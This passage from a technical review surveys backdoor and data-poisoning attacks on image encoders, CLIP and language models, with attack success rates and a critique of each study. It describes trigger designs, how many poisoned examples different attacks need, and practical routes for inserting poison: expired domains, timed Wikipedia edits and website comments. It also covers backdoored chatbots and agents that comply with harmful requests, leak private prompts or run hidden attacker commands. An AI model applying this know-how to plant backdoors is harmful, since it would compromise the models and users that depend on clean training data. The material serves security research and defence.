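Jin and colleagues' own attack survived fine-tuning. They fine-tune several copies of the encoder to imitate what the user will do, and optimise a trigger that works on all of them. They then train the encoder on the backdoor together with the kind of task the user has in mind, and finally suppress the backdoor so that it stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. On the aerial photographs, the trigger caused 87.5% of eligible images to be classified as the target class, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack. On tumour images, the figures were 71.8% and 63.3%. The attacker needs a small dataset for the same kind of task as the user's, with the same target class, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks. Kurita and colleagues' 2020 attack on text models also required the attacker to know the kind of task in advance.

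## Poisoning unlabelled images

An attacker who can only add images to someone else's training set can't change labels or control the loss, so the images themselves must teach the encoder the backdoor. The simplest approach is to include the trigger only in images of the target class.

### Patches on pictures of the target class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues pasted a small coloured square at random positions on photographs of only one target class, such as Rottweilers. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. They added the square to half the photographs of the target class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the data. They then trained encoders on the whole set without labels, and trained a linear classifier on the features of a few clean, labelled photographs.

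They reported false positives instead of ASR. These are test photographs of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class once they carried the square. The test set has 5,000 photographs, 50 of them in the target class, so the maximum is 4,950. The averages over ten pairs of target and trigger were:

| Pretraining method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder | Share of the maximum |
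|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 22.8 | 461.1 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15.4 | 1,442.3 | 29% |
| MSF | 13.0 | 830.2 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 47.4 | 57.6 | 1% |
| RotNet | 48.8 | 62.8 | 1% |

The first three methods train an encoder to match altered views of an image. Jigsaw trains it to predict the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet to predict how far an image has been rotated. Saha and colleagues had expected the attack to fail on these two because neither matches views. Their reasoning may be right, but classifiers built on Jigsaw and RotNet were only about 20% accurate on clean images, against 50% to 60% for the others, so these encoders had learned much less about any class. Results also varied widely with the target and trigger. With MoCo v2, false positives ranged from 96 for pickup trucks to 1,480 for tabby cats.

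Saha and colleagues think the attack works because the square looks almost the same wherever it appears, so detecting it is an easy way to match two views. Because the square appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. Another possible explanation is that one view sometimes contains the square and the other only the dog, so training matches the square to the dog directly. To test this, they let the square appear in only one of the two views. False positives fell from 461 to 52, so the attack seems to need the square in both views.

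### Captions in place of labels

CLIP and similar models learn from images with captions, so an attacker who supplies both can choose which text the model learns to match with an image. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small checkerboard patch on a variety of photographs and gave each one a caption about the target class. For the target "basketball", for example, they took captions containing that word from the training data.

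The attacker pairs the same patch with many different captions so that training changes the image encoder, which the intended backdoor requires. Training can match an image to its caption by changing the features of either one, but when hundreds of captions accompany the same patch, changing the patch's features is easier than changing those of every caption.

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset, or 0.01%. When the model chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes without further training, the ASR was about 50%, compared with 0.1% by chance. Their poisoning rate was a fiftieth of Saha and colleagues', but they still poisoned about half as many images.

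The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 pairs and of 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset reached 2 million pairs. To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis measured strength in these tests by how similar the features of triggered images were to one another. In a backdoored model the average similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. Larger models were easier to attack: the backdoor always worked in an image model with 30 million parameters but never in one with 1 million.

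Placing the patch in a fixed corner worked better when the attacker poisoned fewer than 300 pairs, but random positions worked much better above that number. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which mainly proposes a defence, found that the same method also works with blended and warped triggers.

A caption does much the same job as a label, so these results say little about encoders trained on images alone.

### CTRL's trigger and the similarity of two views

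A small patch is a fragile trigger in image-only training because a random crop can cut it off. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL, which spreads the trigger over the whole image. CTRL first converts the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to express each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, strengthens frequencies 15 and 31, and converts the result back to red, green and blue. In an image 32 pixels wide, 31 is the highest possible frequency and 15 is about half that.

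The ripples repeat across the picture, so every crop contains some of them. Changes to brightness, contrast or saturation apply the same rule across the image, so they can strengthen or weaken the ripples but do not smooth them out. Converting to greyscale removes the ripples because they exist only in the colour channels. Li and colleagues converted a fifth of views to greyscale during training, so both views of an image stayed in colour 64% of the time.

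The attacker adds the trigger only to target-class images. Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model, in which the features of a triggered image are a weighted mixture of those of the clean image $x$ and those of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is larger for a stronger trigger. If $x^+$ and $r^+$ are the same image and trigger in the second view, the similarity of the two views is

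$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) \;+\; \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term compares the clean image with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the cross terms compare the image with the trigger. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the clean term has a weight of 0.49, the trigger term 0.09 and each cross term 0.21.

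Suppose training has brought the clean and trigger similarities to their maximum of 1. If both cross similarities equal $c$, the total is $0.58 + 0.42c$. When the trigger's features are unrelated to the image's, $c$ is 0 and the total is 0.58. Training can then raise the total only by raising $c$, which means moving the trigger's features towards those of the target class. A total of 0.9 requires $c$ to be about 0.76.

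At test time the attacker adds the trigger to an image of another class. That image's own features are roughly at right angles to those of target-class images, so they add almost nothing to its similarity to the target class. The trigger adds $\alpha c$, or about 0.23 in this example. Li and colleagues prove a general version: if the similarity between the two views is within $\epsilon$ of perfect, the average similarity to the target class is at least $\alpha - \epsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is also about 0.23.

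This derivation exaggerates the pressure on the cross terms. Contrastive learning normally uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If the clean parts of the two views match perfectly and the trigger parts do too, the two mixtures are the same vector, so their cosine similarity is 1 for any $c$. The total is 0.58 only because a mixture of two perpendicular vectors is shorter than either one, and the formula does not correct for this.

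Under the model, a trigger in only one view should also work fairly well, since the cross term would then have a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.42 for the two cross terms together. Saha and colleagues' one-view test suggests otherwise, although they used a patch rather than ripples. Li and colleagues did observe triggered images mixing with target-class images in the feature space, but this seems better explained by Saha and colleagues' account, in which the encoder learns to detect the trigger and associates it with the class.

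### What CTRL achieved

Li and colleagues compared CTRL with two earlier attacks: Saha and colleagues' patch, in both random and fixed positions, and PoisonedEncoder, which Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) designed for a different purpose. PoisonedEncoder has no trigger. Instead, the attacker chooses one picture in advance and joins it side by side with a picture from the target class. Two random crops of the combined image sometimes show one picture each, and training on them teaches the encoder to represent the two pictures similarly.

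These are the success rates at a poisoning rate of 1%, together with those of clean encoders:

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None (clean encoder) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| | PoisonedEncoder | 11.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| | Patch, fixed position | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| | Patch, random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
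| CIFAR-100 | None (clean encoder) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| | PoisonedEncoder | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | Patch, fixed position | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | Patch, random position | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | None (clean encoder) | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| | PoisonedEncoder | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Patch, fixed position | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| | Patch, random position | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
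| | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets, so PoisonedEncoder and the fixed patch had no measurable effect. The comparison is unfair to PoisonedEncoder, because an attack on one chosen picture would not be expected to affect thousands of others. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, also at a 1% poisoning rate, the chosen picture received the attacker's label in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the datasets. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

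In their introduction, Li and colleagues report an ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, well above the 85.3% in their main comparison. The abstract also gives the 99% figure, without naming a dataset. They do not say which setting produced it, but it matches a SimCLR test in which they strengthened the trigger at test time. The attacker can keep the ripples faint in the training images, with a magnitude of 50, and use stronger ones later. As Li and colleagues raised the test-time magnitude from 50 to 250, the ASR rose from 36% to 99%. The main comparison used the default attack, with a test-time magnitude of 100, so the 99% figure applies to an attacker who can alter the test image more heavily.

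The ASR also depended on the encoder. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it was 79.8% with MobileNet-V2 but 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2. Li and colleagues call CTRL insensitive to the encoder, which is hard to reconcile with that difference. Reducing the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% lowered the ASR by 61.2 points.

The poisoned images all come from one class, so a poisoning rate of 1% equals a much larger share of that class. Each class of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 makes up about 1% of the data, so the attacker needs as many poisoned images as the target class normally has. On CIFAR-10, the same rate amounts to a tenth of a class.

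CTRL's results also depend on how the victim alters the training images. Li and colleagues used cropping, flipping, colour changes and greyscale, but not the blurring in the original SimCLR recipe. Blurring smooths out fine ripples. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, retested CTRL with blurring and found an ASR of 22.0% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, compared with 81.1% without it. On ImageNet-100 with blurring, CTRL's ASR was between 0.1% and 4.7% across four training methods, which is about chance for most of them. Blurring takes a defender very little effort, although an attacker who expected it could choose lower frequencies.

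### Noisy Alignment

CTRL shares a weakness with Saha and colleagues' patch. During training, the trigger appears only on target-class images, so the encoder never learns to ignore the rest of a triggered image. When the attacker puts the trigger on an image of a panda, the encoder still detects the panda's features, which may outweigh the trigger's.

An attacker who controls training can avoid this. BadEncoder, for example, directly pulls the features of all kinds of triggered images towards those of a target-class picture. Chen, Gui and colleagues split the features $v$ of a triggered image into a part of length $a$ along the target's direction and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the target is then

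$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

The similarity rises if $a$ grows or if the remainder shrinks. With $a = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises it to 0.83 with $a$ unchanged. The remainder includes whatever made the picture look like a panda, which Chen, Gui and colleagues call noise.

Noisy Alignment has an effect similar to BadEncoder's, but the attacker only poisons images. Each poisoned image uses PoisonedEncoder's side-by-side layout, with a target-class picture in one half and an unrelated picture carrying the trigger in the other. When one random crop falls on each half, the victim's training teaches the encoder to match the triggered picture to the target class.

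Most pairs of crops do not fall this way, so Chen, Gui and colleagues worked out which layout gives the most pairs that do. The two pictures should be the same size and touch, with no border, and the trigger should be in the centre of its half. If each crop is half as wide as one picture, and the trigger is a fifth as wide as the picture, their formulas give a crop a 12% chance of containing the whole trigger and none of the other half, and a 33% chance of falling entirely within the target-class picture. In about 8% of pairs, one crop does the first and the other does the second, in either order.

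They tested the attack on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images (0.5%) and a trigger 50 pixels wide:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

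CorruptEncoder arranges objects and triggers so that crops tend to separate them, and BLTO trains a network to generate its triggers. Chen, Gui and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 to 45.9 points for their own attack, but on BYOL, BLTO's raw ASR was 6.2 points higher than theirs. They discount this result because BLTO's trigger also fools clean encoders, and subtracting that effect reduces BLTO's ASR to 47.1%. The correction is reasonable, particularly on CIFAR-10, where BLTO's ASR was about 99% but its trigger already reached 80% to 90% on a clean encoder. Much of BLTO's success there comes from a universal adversarial pattern rather than a backdoor.

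On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's attack success rate was between 72.6% and 85.6%. These figures are not comparable with CTRL's at a 1% poisoning rate, because Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned about 2,500 images. They give the rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The attack fails if the victim trains without random crops, with an attack success rate (ASR) of only 0.9%, which supports the paper's explanation of how the attack works. Removing the crops also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 36.1%, so it is a poor defence.

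The earlier patch attack did far better in this comparison than in Li and colleagues', where it never exceeded 10.2% on ImageNet-100 even at twice the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 pixels across and gave 5 pixels as an example patch width, so their trigger may have been much smaller relative to the image. The length of training and the choice of target class also matter. A ranking of attacks therefore means little unless the same researchers ran all of them in the same way.

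### BadCLIP and image–text models

Carlini and Terzis used an arbitrary checkerboard as the trigger, and training had to create the whole connection between it and the target. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, instead design a patch that a clean CLIP model already associates with the target, so that poisoning has less to change. (An unrelated attack, also called *BadCLIP*, by Bai and colleagues (2024), plants a backdoor through learnable prompts.)

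Liang and colleagues chose "banana" as the target. They keep CLIP's weights fixed and adjust the pixels of the patch to minimise

$$L_t + \lambda_1 \max(0,\; L_p + \lambda_2 L_n + \eta)$$

The term $L_t$ is low when an image with the patch matches descriptions of bananas. $L_p$ is the distance between the features of that image and those of real banana photographs, and $L_n$ rewards distance from the original image without the patch. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\eta$ balance the terms.

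They then put the finished patch on 1,500 images, give each one a real caption about bananas, and mix them into 500,000 image–caption pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. A third of the images are ones that CLIP nearly misclassifies as bananas, a third are as unlike bananas as possible, and the rest are chosen at random.

After further training on this data, CLIP labelled 98.8% of triggered images as bananas without a trained classifier. Older triggers were almost as effective, with a BadNets-style patch achieving 96.3% and a blended pattern 97.7%. But when Liang and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean photographs, BadCLIP's ASR was 99.1%, while none of the five other attacks exceeded 0.18%.

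Carlini and Terzis had noticed that a backdoor could work when CLIP compared images with phrases but fail with a linear classifier, and could not explain why. Liang and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because ordinary poisoning moves triggered images towards the caption "banana", while a linear classifier learns from photographs of bananas, whose features may differ from the caption's. BadCLIP's trigger is designed to match both the caption and the photographs.

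The experiment is limited as evidence about data poisoning in two ways. Liang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished model and assumed that the attacker controls training, although they argue that poisoned data alone would be enough because they use CLIP's standard training procedure. Their main results also don't report the ASR for clean CLIP with the same patch. They optimised the patch to fool clean CLIP, so part of the 98.8% could be an adversarial effect, as with BLTO.

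Noisy Alignment also works on image–text models. When Chen, Gui and colleagues trained a small CLIP model from scratch, the attack reached an ASR of 93.1%, but the model's clean accuracy was only 16.2%. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reported a near-perfect ASR at a 0.3% poisoning rate across five network architectures and eleven datasets.

### Masked images, DINO and larger datasets

A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing the hidden parts of an image, so it has no pairs of views for an attacker to exploit. When Saha and colleagues tried their patch on one such model, MAE, the average number of false positives rose only from 13 to 82 (1.7% of the maximum). Unlike in their other tests, they had fine-tuned the whole model after pretraining, so they could not tell whether the training method or the fine-tuning had weakened the attack.

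In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) help to separate the two. When they trained only an added classifier, a single patch still raised the ASR by just 2.8 points above the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 13.8 points on STL10, another ten-class set of photographs. They attribute this to MAE hiding 75% of each image during training, which often hides the trigger too.

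They therefore put nine copies of the patch on each poisoned image. If masking hid each copy independently with a probability of 75%, at least one would remain visible in 92% of cases. The ASR rose to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL10. The patch's design also mattered. Plain white squares achieved an ASR of 7.2% on STL10, which is below chance, while three coloured patterns achieved between 62.7% and 98.1%. Data poisoning can therefore work without contrastive learning, but this pretraining set had only 20 of ImageNet's classes.

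DINO, a widely used family of encoders, trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same image. It uses no negatives, so it is most similar to BYOL and SimSiam among the methods above. Both are vulnerable to poisoning, and an attack that works by matching crops should in principle affect DINO too. The size of the effect is hard to predict, since Noisy Alignment's ASR on ImageNet-100 was 71.4% with BYOL and 97.1% with SimSiam. The later version, DINOv2, also includes masked prediction, which could weaken a single small trigger as it did with MAE.

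Dataset size is a more serious uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder on the full ImageNet of 1.3 million photographs, and it succeeded in seven of ten trials, but each trial concerned a single chosen picture. Saha and colleagues tested a real trigger on the full ImageNet with MoCo v2, putting the patch on every Rottweiler image, about 1,300 in total or 0.1% of the data. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2% of the maximum. The same target and trigger had reached 9% on ImageNet-100 with half as many poisoned images. However, the trigger also moved some images into similar classes. The five most common wrong labels for triggered images were all dog breeds, so a user who only needed to recognise dogs would have seen a stronger attack.

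Developers have trained image encoders on as many as a billion pictures from the web. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a rate of 0.5% would mean poisoning five million of them. If it needs a fixed number, as Carlini and Terzis found for datasets of up to 3 million image-caption pairs, a few hundred might be enough. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred could also be enough for image-only encoders, but their Rottweiler results give this little support, because the attack had a weaker effect in the larger dataset even with twice as many poisoned images.

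## Poisoning the text that language models learn from

Language models learn largely from public web pages, and how hard they are to poison also depends greatly on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) has to plant a billion of them. But Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough for one kind of backdoor in every model they tried.

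### Getting documents into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned data into well-known datasets. The researchers estimated how much data each method could reach, but did not poison anything.

Creators of captioned-image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had already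 carried out such an attack.

Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each picture, so downloaders can reject any file that has changed. The check also rejects many harmless files. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals exactly.

The other route is Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. The pages were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to be copied before editors undid them. Using records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, though bans and limits on rapid editing would probably reduce this a good deal. They recommended copying pages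 in random order or delaying each snapshot's release so moderators could correct it.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia would affect just under 0.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Wikipedia's share is smaller in Dolma 3, a newer collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of documents, so the same edits would affect only about 0.004%. However, 6.5% of English Wikipedia is still about 400,000 articles.

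Graf and colleagues studied a route with wider reach, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Of the web pages they sampled, 3.4% had a comment section. When they inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed Dolma 3's filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training data. Adverts did not work because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which the crawler does not do.

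The estimate does not account for spam protection, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. It is also doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of claims meant to bias the model.

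Instruction data, the example conversations that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, is smaller than pretraining data, and developers check it more closely. They often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this would be.

### Which behaviours survive instruction and preference training

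Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted behaviours survive both steps. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing chatbots. The later training used a different format, one that an outside attacker would not know.

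| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten extraction attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

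The last of these has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as defined here. It would affect every user who asked about the topic.

The failure with harmful requests is hard to interpret. Safety training may have erased the backdoor, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues conclude, but the trigger still changed the models' answers, often into repetitive nonsense. The researchers suspect their models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently in the first place. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which planted backdoors by fine-tuning instead, found that the backdoors survived safety training.

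Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect, but 0.0001% did not. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the amount.

### 250 documents in models of different sizes

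Souly and colleagues separated the two by giving larger models more clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

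At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the data shrinks as the training set grows:

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Just 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor in both the smallest and the largest model, even though the largest trained on almost 22 times as much text. By the end of training, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The researchers regard a rise of 50 as noticeable damage to the text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after the model had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

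Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. This is consistent with the earlier results of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose attack had to persist through further training and failed with 100,000 poisoned tokens but worked with a million.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean ones. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on more of it probably does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

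To test a second behaviour, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. In a further test, every example in each step was poisoned. The backdoor became strong after about four steps, whether the model had previously trained for 35,000 steps or 142,000. At 1,024 examples per step, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, so 250 is not a general threshold.

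More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. Training aimed directly at the behaviour was much more effective, and 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate in Pythia close to zero. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 72 models would survive realistic instruction and safety training.

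### The same comparison in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger phrase and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the curve

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

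According to this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. Increasing the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

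Two conditions limit these results. First, the poisoned examples were scattered through the data. When the researchers put them all at the beginning in the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero. Second, the extra clean data consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether many more refusals would protect the model.

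### Poisoned examples that only answer "Sure"

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor using training data that contained no harmful answers, so a developer could not catch it by searching for them. They took harmful requests that a model already refused, added a single word as the trigger, and gave "Sure" as the complete answer. They mixed these with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were answered with refusals, and a larger set of harmless instructions.

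With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the fine-tuned models answered "Sure" to almost every triggered request. Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, often went on to give the harmful answer, although the fine-tuning data contained no such answers. Their ASR reached about 80%. On average, the trigger made a harmful answer about five times as likely. GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure". The number of poisoned examples needed was much the same for both Llama models, for common and rare trigger words, and in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

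Tan and colleagues describe "Sure" as a switch between refusing and complying. A simpler explanation also seems to fit. After "Sure", a helpful answer is more likely than a refusal, so fine-tuning would only have to teach the model to open with that word, because it could already write the rest. This would also explain why so few examples were enough.

The requests in the poisoned data are harmful, so a filter that examined questions as well as answers could flag one answered with "Sure". The harmful requests may also be necessary for the attack to work. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairing "Sure" with harmless questions produced an ASR of only about 10%.

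### When the number is not enough

Two studies from 2026 tested the count rule on agents, language models that can run commands on a computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to add a hidden, harmful command once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their standard of a 90% ASR, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. Most runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples reached it.

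Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so these experiments tested dilution over a narrower range than the hundredfold one Souly and colleagues used.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. Pallakonda and colleagues' clean examples were the same conversations with an earlier date and no harmful command, so the model learned from them when to behave normally. An attacker on the open web would rarely face this limit, because there is far more clean text than they could add.

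*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were backdoored during pretraining and then trained as agents on clean data. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's code. With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, the backdoor survived instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in a user's own request, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The average success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string, the success rate within 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

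The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Those results came from ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Imitation chats, like those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

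In their experiments, 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results after all training, again allowing 32 attempts, were erratic:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

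The three figures fit neither account, since they differ too much for only the number of documents to matter, and the smallest model does not have the highest figure, as it should if only the share mattered. But each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the 0.1% rate had ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the table is not enough to decide between the two accounts. It does show that the number of documents needed for gibberish is a poor guide to the number needed for a working command in a finished agent. Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues' backdoors also survived instruction and preference training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate this.

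Graf and colleagues' experiments provide another test, although they reported their results as rates. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival and measured how much more often the models preferred it. Each model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to work out the approximate number of poisoned tokens and compare models with similar numbers but very different shares:

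| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Added preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A tenfold difference in the poisoned share had little effect when the number of poisoned tokens was similar. This extends the pattern to a planted preference, at least before instruction training. After that training, most of the added preference disappeared, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of added preference, while the 709-million-parameter model kept only 0.9.

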